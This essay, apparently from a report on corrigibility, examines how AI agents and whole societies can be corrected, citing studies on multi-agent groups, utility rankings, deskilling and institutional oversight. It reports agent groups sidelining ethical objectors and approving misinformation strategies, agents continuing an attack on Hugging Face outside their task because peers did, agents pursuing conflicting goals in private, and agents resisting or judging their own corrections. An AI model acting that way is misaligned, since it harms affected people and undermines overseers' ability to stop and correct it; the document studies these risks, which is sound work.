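Suppose somebody charges each firm 3.5 for running its system. A firm then loses 0.5 by running it, whatever the others do, so all ten stop. Each ends up with 0, and nobody pays the charge. Any charge above 3 works if the firms can't avoid it. If inspectors detect only half the running systems, the charge has to be above 6. If the government shares the revenue equally among the ten firms, each gets back a tenth of what it pays, so the charge has to be above about 3.33.

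A charge barely above 3 would be too low if the firms differed. Suppose one firm's system earned it 6. With a charge of 3.5, the firm would still gain 6 − 1 − 3.5 = 1.5 by running the system, though this would cost the ten firms 10 in total. A charge of 9, which is what each system costs the other nine firms, would stop the firm from running it. A firm whose system earned 12 would still run it and keep 2, and its payment could repay each of the other nine the 1 it lost. Korinek and Balwit call taxes a classic fix for externalities, preferable to a ban when an activity has some use, and point out that the revenue can go to the people harmed.

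No owner can impose this charge, because she has no authority over the other nine. In this example, parliament could do it by letting the planning office charge a filing fee. Foreign firms would pay the fee too, since anyone who wants a permit has to file there. The first few filings could be free, so that a family extending its kitchen wouldn't have to pay.

Often no such office exists, and a government can charge only the firms in its own country. If seven of the ten were at home, those seven would stop and have −3 each, which is better than −6, while the three abroad would have 1 each. If four were at home, the charge would leave them at −6, where they started, and if two were, they would fall to −8. A country with only a few of the firms would therefore lose by acting alone and would need an agreement with others. The AI companies that paused training in 2026 were in a similar position,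 since their competitors could carry on. Korinek and Balwit regard individual countries as the most important level for many questions, because most laws originate there, but they add that countries also compete, especially over military technology.

Whoever sets the charge also has to know how the systems affect people outside the ten firms. If each running system gave the public a benefit worth 7, every system would add 1 to the total, because the public would gain more than the firms lost. This can happen in a price war. If the slow planning office also delayed thousands of families, the harm would be well above 10. Korinek and Balwit suggest impact assessments for AI systems, modelled on the ones governments require before a highway or an airport is built. They note that operators may have too little incentive to find out on their own whom they are harming.

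### What groups of AI agents do

The ten firms compete, so it isn't surprising that they fail to help one another. Großmann argues that even agents that work for the same owner can't be relied on to do better, because alignment doesn't "compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the experiments he cites. The researchers gave the same tasks to a single AI model and to groups of agents built on that model. In ten of the tasks, the group acted as a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on real cases in which American federal agencies had acted against companies, including a bank that had discriminated in its lending. In the other two tasks,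 the group wrote software. One program recommended news articles to get as many views as possible, and false stories got more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The researchers scored each result on how well it served the business goal and how ethical it was. An AI grader judged the ethics of the proposals against the published principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the software, the researchers counted the false articles it recommended and the sepsis cases it missed.

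With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better than the single model on business but worse on ethics, where their proposals scored 2.92 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. The single model refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from groups, and they agreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single model's proposals an average of 0.72 and the groups' 0.38.

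The agents' messages suggest why. Managers split the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored ethical concerns that weren't in their instructions. Some agents with broader jobs objected by email, but the others ignored them and later left them off emails. In one software run, an agent approved a strategy that maximised misinformation at another agent's request, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

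The ethics gap depended heavily on the model, and much less on the number of agents or whether they were arranged in a hierarchy or a flat group. With Opus 4.5, the gap on a scale from 0 to 1 shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. It stayed at about 0.14 in the news task, where the single model and the groups improved by the same amount. The gap was also mostly absent in two OpenAI models, but this was because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a group, and groups built on GPT-5-Mini struggled with basics such as email format. So working in a group doesn't always make agents behave worse, but a single model's good behaviour doesn't guarantee that a group built on it will behave well.

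Großmann adds that none of the experiments he cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. In one he describes, agents conformed to one another and drifted towards the opposite of the position each held by default. In another, agents with a shared goal began to pursue conflicting ones once they could talk privately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents continued although they had recognised that the attack was outside their task. At least one gave as a reason that its peers were doing it.

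A group of agents can be unsafe even if every member passes every test. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this for two agents that are each safe on every input. It counts an agent as safe if the agent never asks to run a dangerous program in any situation it can reach during its own run. A second agent can put it in a situation it would never have reached alone. The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often.

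Shen and colleagues never tried to stop or redirect a group, so their results bear on corrigibility only indirectly. But they suggest a problem that testing each agent separately would miss. Suppose the office manager has eight assistants preparing a bid, and she suspends one of them for inventing figures. It stops at once. To the other seven, it now looks much like an agent that has declined to take part, and in the consultancy tasks the others carried on without those agents. The seven might share out its work and submit the bid with the same figures. The manager needs a way to stop the whole bid as well as each assistant, and she should test it on the group.

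### Parts that resist in a whole that people can correct

A whole can also be easier to correct than its parts. Voters can remove a president who wants to stay, and a ministry can give a stubborn supplier's contract to someone else. Neither needs the resisting part to agree, because both can replace it.

*Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies this idea to groups of AI agents. It notes that human organisations rely on structure rather than assuming that their members are reliably aligned with the organisation's goals, and argues that structure can also make a group of unreliable AI agents reliable. In one test, a group had the impossible task of writing a literature review from raw search transcripts alone. Over five rounds it went from trying to fabricate the review to refusing and proposing alternatives, though nobody had told it to. The evidence is thin, because the group's work included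 writing the paper, and because the senior author instructed the agents, corrected errors and settled disputes, so the group wasn't relying on structure alone.

The welfare agency can replace a supplier only if the others have enough spare capacity. Suppose four suppliers each decide 250 of the agency's 1,000 claims a day, and each could handle 350. If one refuses to change its system, the minister can end its contract, because the other three have room for 300 more claims. If two refuse at once, the minister can't replace both without leaving 300 households a day in a queue, because the remaining two have room for only 200 of the 500 claims. If all four run the same AI model and the model itself resists correction, changing suppliers won't help.

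The part that resists correction also must not control how it is replaced. A president who appoints the people who count the votes may be harder to remove than a more stubborn president who doesn't.

Replacing people doesn't fix a problem caused by their situation. If all ten building firms changed hands, the new owners would gain the same 3 by running their systems, so all ten firms would still run them. A charge works whoever owns the firms.

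The power to replace parts also doesn't make a correction good, and a society sometimes depends on parts that resist. The groups in Shen and colleagues' study dropped the agents that objected on ethical grounds and got the proposal their client had asked for. A government that can replace every official who refuses an order can use that power to correct a lazy ministry or to turn an honest one against the public.

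### Corrigible AI and the power of its owner

Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all comply is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If 100 corrigible AI agents do the same work, and nothing limits what their principal may order, all of them comply. Officials give less protection than this calculation implies, because a ruler can replace the ones who refuse, and people who see their colleagues comply are more likely to comply themselves. Still, replacing officials takes time and attracts attention.

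Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make a more general argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical AI that surpasses people in virtually every cognitive ability. They reason that if misaligned AGI could overpower humanity, so could any group whose wishes AGI reliably carried out. Misuse on that scale seems to require alignment, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that doesn't do what they want. Corrigibility adds to the danger because whoever gains the power to correct a system can also repurpose it for any end, including a catastrophic one.

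Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss several replies, including aligning the AI with everybody whose interests matter morally, so that it serves them all. They accept that this removes any logical link between alignment and misuse. In practice, though, developers can use the same training methods to give a finished system different goals, and a little further training is often enough to undo its safeguards.

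Another is to give the AI its owners' present goals and not update them when the owners' goals change. This static alignment would make long-term schemes harder to carry out, because the system's goals and its owners' would eventually diverge. But the owners would then have a powerful system that no longer shares their goals, which is the danger corrigibility exists to prevent. Corrigibility fits better with what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call dynamic alignment, in which the system's goals keep up with its owners', but that allows more sophisticated misuse.

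Designers could also give the AI a goal of resisting misuse. A sufficiently capable agent would probably succeed at this in most cases, but its training might not cover every kind of misuse, and few customers want an assistant that resists them. The agent would also have to judge what counts as misuse. If it mistook a proper correction for misuse and resisted it, it would be incorrigible when its judgement was bad.

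Syed and colleagues try to avoid this by distinguishing a corrigible agent, which defers to its legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. This deals with thieves and impostors, but not with the office manager who tells her assistant to pay her brother's firm first, because she is its legitimate principal even though her order is improper. Syed and colleagues consider it unsolved how to design agents that defer to legitimate authority and still refuse misuse.

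Korinek and Balwit suggest a way to limit which orders an agent will follow without relying on its judgement. Society can impose some rules directly on AI systems, as well as on the people who operate them. A corporation then has less room to behave badly through its systems. They argue that some rules may even become easier to enforce, because bias is easier to establish in an algorithm than it was in individual loan officers. A lending system could refuse anyone's order to discriminate and still stop as soon as its owner asked.

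This suggests treating shutdown and redirection differently, which none of these works does. An owner who can only stop a system gains little power over other people, while one who can give it any goal may gain much more. So she could have an unrestricted right to stop the lending system, but only a limited right to change what it does. The exception is a system that many people depend on. For example, the owner of the only system that pays benefits could extract a lot from a government by threatening to switch it off.

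Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung emphasise governance most. They think that outside risk assessments, clear liability for harm and less racing between developers would reduce the dangers of both misaligned and misused AI, whereas technical methods often reduce one and increase the other. They support this with examples rather than measurements, and they admit that some policies have opposing effects. For instance, publishing a powerful model so that anyone can run it prevents a few owners from monopolising it but gives more people the chance to misuse it.

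The same difficulty appears in the planning office. If one person owned all ten building firms, she would switch off every system even without a charge, because each one would earn her 4 and cost her 10. But if the costs fell on the public, she would run all ten, earning 40 while the public lost 100, and there would be no rival owner to object. Korinek and Balwit consider an owner who cares about everyone else as much as about himself. They say he would solve the problem of social alignment until he misread what society wanted or society changed its mind, and would then become a dictator.

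A parliament that sets a filing fee needs much less power than such an owner. It can change the decisions of all ten firms without commanding any of their systems. If it sets the fee badly, voters can elect a new parliament to change it.

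## Keeping the means of correction in working order

Voters can replace a parliament that set a bad filing fee only if elections still take place, and the new parliament can change the fee only if the planning office still has staff who know how. Elections and expertise can both lapse through neglect, without anyone resisting a correction. Two of the four conditions in the 2015 paper "Corrigibility" address this problem in a single agent. The agent should repair safeguards that break, or at least report the fault, and every agent it creates should be corrigible too.

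### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's design gives an agent five separate utilities, or scores, with weights far enough apart that a gain on a less important one can't make up for a loss on a more important one. The illustrative weights below suit a task worth between −1 and 1.

| Utility | How the agent scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 15 |
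| Switch access | Up to −1 for changing how likely the off switch is to work | 14 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells people is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Caution | Up to −1 for changing how achievable a range of other goals is | 3 |
| Task | Whatever the work is worth | 1 |

Suppose the office assistant wants to pay an invoice. Paying is worth 1 to its task, not paying is worth −1, and neither affects the switch or the caution score. If it pays without asking, it gets −15 + 4 + 1 = −10. If it lies to get the manager's approval, it gets 15 − 4 + 1 = 12. If it asks honestly and she refuses, it gets 15 + 4 − 1 = 18. So it asks honestly even when it is certain she will refuse.

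Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, an agent with large enough gaps between its weights always waits for approval, leaves its off switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps, and pursues its task only within those limits. In the off-switch game, a machine defers to a person only as long as her judgement is worth having. Nayebi's agent waits even if she decides badly, because waiting itself earns the highest score. But she has to approve everything, and a caseworker who had to approve 1,000 claims a day would soon stop reading them.

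The proof also allows for imperfect training. The probability that the agent breaks one of these rules in a single decision is at most a constant times its combined error in learning the scores and in planning. With the weights above, the constant is about 1.4, so a combined error of 0.01 means the agent breaks a rule in at most about 1.4 percent of cases.

The extension to many rounds is much weaker. It assumes that each safety margin exceeds anything the agent could gain or lose later. Let γ be the value of a reward one round ahead, relative to the same reward now. The amount the agent could gain or lose later is then more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times the weight on caution, while the margin protecting caution can't exceed that weight. So γ has to be below one ninth, which describes an agent that hardly cares about the next round. The bound on violations also multiplies the agent's error by a factor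 that grows more than ninefold with each round and exceeds 400 million after ten. A separate guarantee that people benefit over many rounds requires every safe round to be as valuable as the best possible one, and even then it allows no error. These proofs offer little assurance about an assistant that works for a month.

Nayebi assumes that every program the agent starts receives the same five utilities, which satisfies the condition on successors. If an attacker rewrites one of these programs, no general method can establish whether it will ever misbehave. An agent could run another program and do harm only if that program eventually finishes, so a method that could judge every agent could also determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Nayebi shows that checking an agent for a limited number of steps is feasible, but the result covers only those steps.

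### The broken pause button

Nayebi's scoring does less to meet the condition on repair. In the earlier example, a software update disconnects the manager's pause button. The formula for switch access penalises any change in whether the switch works, for better or worse, so the assistant would lose points by reconnecting the button. It needn't report the fault either, because the truthfulness score covers only what the assistant says and doesn't penalise silence.

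Designers could penalise only changes for the worse, but the assistant would have no reason to fix the button. If they rewarded each repair, the assistant would gain from faults and have no reason to prevent them. A better rule might award points for every hour the button works, which would give the assistant a reason to both prevent and fix faults. But it would also give the assistant a reason to stop the manager from removing the button, even if she had a good reason to.

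*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* avoids such rules by making corrigibility the agent's only goal. The assistant would order supplies because its principal asked, and would attach no value of its own to having them. It would regard itself as a tool that may have flaws and try to help her find and fix them. Both upkeep conditions follow from this goal, since a pause button that doesn't work or a helper that won't stop makes her less able to correct the assistant.

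The argument against a second goal is that the agent would have a reason to protect that goal, like the assistant that wanted to pay as many invoices as possible on time. Supporters of the approach add that corrigibility is a simpler training target than all of human values. Like Christiano, they also expect a mostly corrigible agent to let people correct its remaining flaws.

This may not hold for every near miss. Training might produce an assistant that accepts correction only from people it considers competent. It would resist a manager it thought foolish, including when she tried to remove that condition. Even if training succeeded, the assistant would carry out a harmful order after checking that its principal understood the consequences. The single goal covers repair, which Nayebi's design omits, but it has no proof comparable to those for Nayebi's design.

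### Repair and succession in a society

A society's safeguards can fail as quietly as the pause button. Suppose 40 people a day appeal against the welfare agency's refusals, and five judges each hear eight appeals a day. Two judges retire and nobody replaces them. The other three hear 24 appeals a day, so the queue grows by 16 a day, and after 250 working days 4,000 households are waiting. The AI system still carries out every ruling and nobody has blocked an appeal, but the finance ministry saves money while claimants wait.

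Parliament could make it expensive for the ministry to leave tribunal posts empty by ruling that an appeal succeeds if no judge hears it within 90 days. Unfounded appeals would succeed too, so the rule would encourage people to file them unless the tribunal heard nearly all appeals in time.

The condition on successors applies whenever an institution hands its work to another. Suppose the agency's contract with its supplier gives the minister the right to inspect the system and take back the work it does. If each renewal has a 90 percent chance of keeping that clause, the chance that it survives five renewals is 59 percent. If a law required the clause in every such contract, including those with subcontractors, keeping it would not depend on each negotiator remembering it.

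Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes how a whole legislature could lose control in this way. After a very capable AI system does well in one field, the legislature delegates another to it, and then another. Each step has democratic approval, but together they leave the legislature with little authority of its own. Rost therefore requires that identifiable human institutions hold the power to override such a system, and that they can use this power in practice with the abilities they already have.

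One of Rost's examples is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months, and only to preserve the existing constitution. In 458 BC Cincinnatus ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost attributes the institution's success to a community that expected dictators to step down and could punish those who didn't. Modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies, because the procedures for granting them are stronger than those for ending them. An expiry date helps by putting the burden on whoever wants to keep the power. Expiry dates also suit software that people can check only for a limited period, because approval can end when the checking does.

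### Losing the skill to take the work back

Suppose the agency employs 100 caseworkers who could take over from the AI system. One in ten leaves each year, and the replacements have only ever worked with the system. After ten years, about 35 of the original 100 remain. The agency still employs 100 caseworkers, but about 65 of them have never decided a claim without the system.

Skills may also fade in people who stay. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen during bowel examinations. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three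 months or so before and after its introduction.

The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before they had AI, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients they later examined without it. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. When the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which was better than without it but apparently no better than before they had it.

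Other changes could explain at least part of the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, so the patients may have differed and the doctors may have had less time for each. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, and Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the length of this inspection could make a large difference. The fall was also greatest at the two centres that had found the most adenomas, so some of it may be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

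*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found none in a newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about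 five percentage points, so the trial doesn't refute the Polish result.

Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. The studies give little support to the obvious candidate, regular practice. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later examinations without AI, so if their decline was real, that much practice didn't prevent it. The Norwegian doctors used AI throughout the middle phase and showed no clear loss. Neither study covered years of use, or people who had never learned to work unaided.

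The welfare agency therefore has more reason to worry about trained staff leaving than about staff forgetting how to do the job. New caseworkers could learn the job without the system before they start using it. Experienced caseworkers could also decide a sample of claims without it, so that the agency would at least learn whether they were getting worse.

### Rules that a majority can't easily repeal

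Parliament could pass laws on tribunal posts, contract clauses and training, but the next parliament could repeal them, perhaps because it looks wasteful to train people for work that a machine does. The danger is greater with elections. If an ordinary majority could abolish them, one bad parliament could end correction for all later voters. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change.

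Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, uses both forms. Most amendments need a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament. Article 79(3) bans some altogether, including amendments that affect the principles of human dignity and democratic government. The drafters had reason to doubt that a high threshold was enough. In March 1933, with the Communist members excluded, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act by the required two-thirds majority, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. Article 146 still lets the German people replace the Basic Law by freely adopting a new constitution.

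Honduras had a stricter rule and a worse result. Its 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term, prohibited any amendment of that limit and removed from office any official who proposed one. In April 2015 the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber set the limit aside. President Juan Orlando Hernández then stood again, and the electoral authorities declared him the winner of a disputed election in 2017. Because of the ban on amendment, legislators had no lawful way to relax the limit, even if most voters had wanted them to, but the few judges who interpreted the constitution could remove it.

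### An order to stop being corrigible

The same puzzle arises with a single agent. Suppose the manager is tired of colleagues meddling with the assistant and orders it never to accept another change to its instructions. If it obeys, she can't change her mind later, but if it refuses, it disobeys its principal.

*Why should corrigible agents favor the present* argues that an agent should follow the latest order because the principal must keep the ability to correct it. The same reason counts against obeying an order that ends this ability. So even a thoroughly corrigible agent needs one rule that its principal cannot repeal, which is to refuse such orders. The assistant could still accept milder restrictions, such as requiring a second signature for changes, because the manager and a colleague could lift them later.

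Nayebi's ranking entrenches this rule by placing access to the switch above the task. But the same formula would protect a broken switch as well as a working one, and constitutional rules can have the same defect. If a constitution required five judges to hear every appeal together, the rule would protect claimants at first but keep most of them waiting once appeals rose tenfold.

Some people would allow an agent to refuse much more. They think it should accept a correction only if its designers would have wanted that correction had they known enough. They argue that an agent that accepts every correction will serve whoever seizes control of it, and that a ruler with enough such agents would no longer need officials or soldiers who might refuse. If each change of government carried a 2 percent chance of bringing such a ruler to power, the chance of getting at least one would reach about 64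 percent after 50 changes. They also argue that a fully obedient agent could get its way by influencing the orders it receives, whereas an agent that tests each correction against its designers' intentions would gain nothing from this.

The 64 percent figure assumes that the risk stays at 2 percent, but entrenched rules exist to lower that risk. The more serious objection is that the agent must judge what its designers would have wanted. If training has distorted that judgement, the agent may reject the corrections that would repair it. An agent that refuses only orders that would prevent later correction needs less judgement, because it has to know whether people could undo the order, not whether the order is wise. Under this narrower rule, the agent would still obey a manager who told it to pay her brother's firm first, so courts and auditors would have to deal with her.

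### Stable institutions as a danger and a protection

AI could make entrenched rules far more durable. According to *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. An institution could store its goal in many places and correct copying errors. In a hard case, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI system and ask what the copy would do, so gradual drift in the working systems needn't change the result. AI staff that shared the goal also wouldn't refuse orders or join a coup.

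Forethought makes a claim about what is feasible, not what is likely. It is more confident that AI systems could store their goals than that they would keep them. For its longest estimates, it assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers support the institution.

Such an institution would be disastrous if it enforced badly chosen values that nobody could revise. Forethought also gives a reason to want some stability, since democracy and human rights may not last without it. A society with some fixed chance each year of becoming permanently stuck will almost certainly get stuck eventually, so avoiding all entrenchment doesn't keep the future open. People might have to entrench something to prevent a worse and more rigid order. Forethought therefore finds it plausible that an institution should be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic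 voting and moral reflection.

An institution that protects the means of correction needs many of the same powers as one that could destroy them. An AI system strong enough to stop anyone from abolishing elections could also enforce their abolition if its goal were wrong or somebody replaced it. As with the Honduran court, much would depend on who decided what counted as a proper vote. This is a reason to divide enforcement among courts, electoral bodies and officials who can check one another, even though a single powerful enforcer might make the rule more durable.

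### A test for what to entrench

Forethought's exception for endorsed sources of change suggests a test for whether to entrench a rule. If people who repealed the rule by mistake could restore it the next year by ordinary means, it doesn't need special protection. If the rule itself proved to be a mistake and keeping it would stop people from changing a policy they had come to regret, they shouldn't entrench it in that form.

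| Rule | If people repeal it by mistake | If they keep it by mistake | Entrench it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An election at least every four years | They may never get the vote that would restore it | They can still change any policy | Yes |
| Appeals to a tribunal that the agency doesn't control | Wrongful refusals become harder to discover | Some cases take longer | Yes, but not the number of judges |
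| Enough caseworkers who can decide claims unaided | Training new ones takes years | The agency pays for staff it doesn't need | Yes, but let parliament set the number |
| One term for each president | An incumbent can use the office to stay in power | Voters lose one candidate | Yes, with a slow way to amend it |
| The income limit for benefits | The next parliament can restore it | Claimants are stuck with an outdated limit | No |
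| A ban on AI in deciding claims | Parliament can restore it if trained staff remain | People can't adopt a better system | No |

An absolute ban on repeal is easiest to defend for the first rule, because a majority that abolished elections would take that choice away from every later majority. For the other rules, a slow process for making changes is safer. Parliament might have to approve a change twice by a two-thirds vote, with an election in between. In a parliament of 300, any 101 members could then block a change. This would protect the tribunal from a hasty majority, but it would also protect an outdated income limit, so details like that should stay in ordinary law.

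An entrenched rule also works only if people can still do what it provides for. A constitutional right to take work back from the benefits system is worthless if no caseworker can decide a claim without the system. The agency saves money whenever a trained caseworker leaves and nobody trains a replacement, so the rule on caseworkers needs someone outside the agency to count the trained ones and publish the number.

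## Testing whether a society can still be corrected

The minister can use a published count of trained caseworkers to check that one thing she would need for a correction is still there, but not to find out whether the correction would succeed. The direct way to find out with a single AI model is to order the correction many times and count the failures, as researchers have done with thousands of shutdown requests.

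### One society, few trials

Testers can copy a model, put each copy in the same situation, change one detail and try again. If 1,000 independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent, because a model that failed more often than that would pass all 1,000 less than one time in twenty. This is strong evidence, but only for situations like the ones in the test.

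Nobody can copy a society to test it repeatedly, and a government can't responsibly switch off its benefits system a thousand times. Suppose a country has attempted three large corrections in living memory, and all three succeeded. Its failure rate could still be as high as 63 percent, since at that rate three successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats the three corrections as repeats of one trial, when each changed the laws and interests that affected the next. All three may also have happened before the country relied on AI.

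The remaining evidence is indirect. Records show how institutions responded to people who reported problems, drills show whether a fallback works, and large past corrections show how long the whole process can take.

### What the records should show

In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) reviews writing on AI sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the AI it depends on, and argues that owning data centres and models doesn't by itself enable a country to revise its decisions about them. For that it needs what Tran calls collective learning capacity, which has five conditions to look for. Institutions must recognise and retain relevant knowledge, pass it on to other institutions, protect people who raise serious challenges, authorise corrections, and preserve a feasible alternative or exit.

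The table applies these conditions to the welfare agency.

| Condition | In the welfare agency | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise and retain knowledge | Staff can tell when a refusal is wrong, and still can after the supplier leaves | The number of staff who attended a course | An evaluation of the system that staff did without the supplier |
| Pass it on | Tribunal rulings reach the people who set the agency's rules | A shared database | A rule that changed because of a ruling |
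| Protect challenge | A caseworker can report a fault without risking her job | A written complaints policy | What happened to the careers of people who complained |
| Authorise correction | Somebody has to answer her report and can change the system | An advisory panel | Reasoned replies, and the changes that followed |
| Preserve an alternative | The agency can decide claims in another way | A contractual right to leave | A completed trial of leaving |

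Tran calls the link between the third and fourth conditions authoritative corrigibility, meaning an institution's capacity to connect a well-supported challenge to a decision that can change practice. It requires a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned reply that others can review, and the practical power to carry out the reply. An advisory panel doesn't provide this if its findings never reach whoever controls the contract. The authority may keep the system if it documents its reasons and safeguards and can still revise the decision. The 2015 conditions demand more of an agent, which has to stop whether or not it finds the order well supported.

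The fifth condition, retained option value, is an institution's practical ability to change course after it has committed resources. The agency could modify its system, move to another supplier, return to a simpler process, or drop the system while still paying benefits. Tran counts a tested move, a funded continuity plan and staff who still know the work as evidence that such options exist, and a list of other suppliers as weaker evidence. Keeping spare staff and running rehearsals makes the agency less efficient in the short term.

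Tran illustrates the two terms with a pair of imaginary hospitals. In one, an oversight committee can order a system suspended, but the hospital has no safe way to treat patients without it. The other could easily switch to a different system, but nobody there has to consider challenges to the current one. An inspector who checked only for an authority, or only for an alternative, would wrongly pass one of the hospitals.

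Tran proposes collecting the evidence through process tracing, which means reconstructing a case step by step. Researchers would establish when a problem became visible, whether the information left the organisation where it arose, whether people could keep raising the problem without retaliation, how the authority replied, and whether a workable alternative remained. A gap in the sequence shows where correction failed. Researchers would also have to rule out other explanations. If the welfare agency dropped its supplier a month after receiving many complaints, it may have listened to claimants or found a cheaper supplier. The sample should include systems that institutions kept after a review, as well as those they cancelled or decided not to buy.

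Nobody has yet tested the five conditions in this way. Tran describes them as theoretical propositions and leaves open whether all five are necessary or whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. They are useful as a checklist, but adding them up into a score would assume that one can make up for another.

### What national indicators leave out

Governments and international bodies already publish many figures on how well countries are prepared for AI. Tran examined three sets, from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and found that they largely do not measure how correction operates or whether exit is feasible.

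The OECD's index scores 38 countries on five components. The United States scores 0.87 for its policy environment, about twice the median of 0.44, and 0.73 for research and development, against a median of 0.345. Neither score shows whether an American agency could leave its supplier. According to World Bank data, France had 30 percent more researchers per million people in 2023 than in 2013, but this doesn't show whether a French hospital keeps its expertise when a contract ends. Tran found no direct national measure of retained alternatives in any of the three datasets. The closest thing to a measure of correction was evidence that some formal arrangements exist.

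Similarly, the literature on the United States, China and France documents resources and formal rules far better than it documents particular challenges that led to an authorised response and a change in practice. Tran treats this as missing evidence and doesn't conclude that any of the three countries lacks the capacity for correction. A country's ranking for AI readiness is therefore not evidence of whether it could change course.

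### Planted errors and rehearsed exits

Institutions could produce better figures on their own ability to correct errors. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose that safety reviews ask whether an AI system improves or degrades this ability. Before counting faster work as progress, reviewers would assess whether people can trace, contest and audit decisions, whether experts can override them, whether the institution uses varied sources, and whether it learns from near misses. The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, but it suggests measures, including the average time to detect an error and recover from it, and the share of seriously wrong outputs corrected before they have consequences.

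They also warn of "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer signs off decisions without the time, evidence or authority to judge them. A low override rate can't reveal this, because it may mean either that the system decides well or that the review is a formality. Planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them helps to distinguish the two.

Suppose the welfare agency's system recommends 4,000 refusals in a month, and caseworkers overturn 100 of them, all rightly. The agency also mixes in 100 invented claims with refusals it knows to be wrong, and the caseworkers catch 10. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the caseworkers caught about a tenth of the real errors too, so there were about 1,000, and roughly 900 claimants were wrongly refused benefits. If the caseworkers had caught 90 of the planted errors, the same 2.5 percent override rate on real claims would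 have implied about 111 real errors, of which about 11 got through.

Correcting a system requires both catching an error and changing the system. *Alignment as Institutional Design* lists three properties that make a single AI system, built from competing modules, correctable. The system is transparent if human monitors can observe and interpret its current state, sensitive if drift towards misalignment produces signals they can detect, and responsive if it moves in the intended direction when they intervene, without ignoring the adjustment or overreacting. Applying these properties to a public agency is a small inference, because the paper borrows them from the study of institutions.

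The minister can test responsiveness by raising the penalty for wrongful refusals in one district and checking whether such refusals fall there without a jump in overpayments. She could test whether she can exit by having the same district decide its claims without the system for two weeks each year. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend incident drills, and from this one she would also learn how many claims the staff can handle and how much the fallback costs. She needs both figures to judge how long she has left to act.

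### Two corrections to measure against

Two corrections that involved nearly every country give some idea of how long a whole society takes to change course, which drills on one agency can't show.

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1974, from the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland | 1920s, from doctors |
| Decision | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Country by country, with a UN-led campaign from 2002 |
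| Effect on the cause | Levels over Antarctica peaked around 2000 | Last sales in July 2021 |
| Effect on the harm | Recovery expected between about 2040 and 2066 | More than 1.2 million premature deaths avoided each year |

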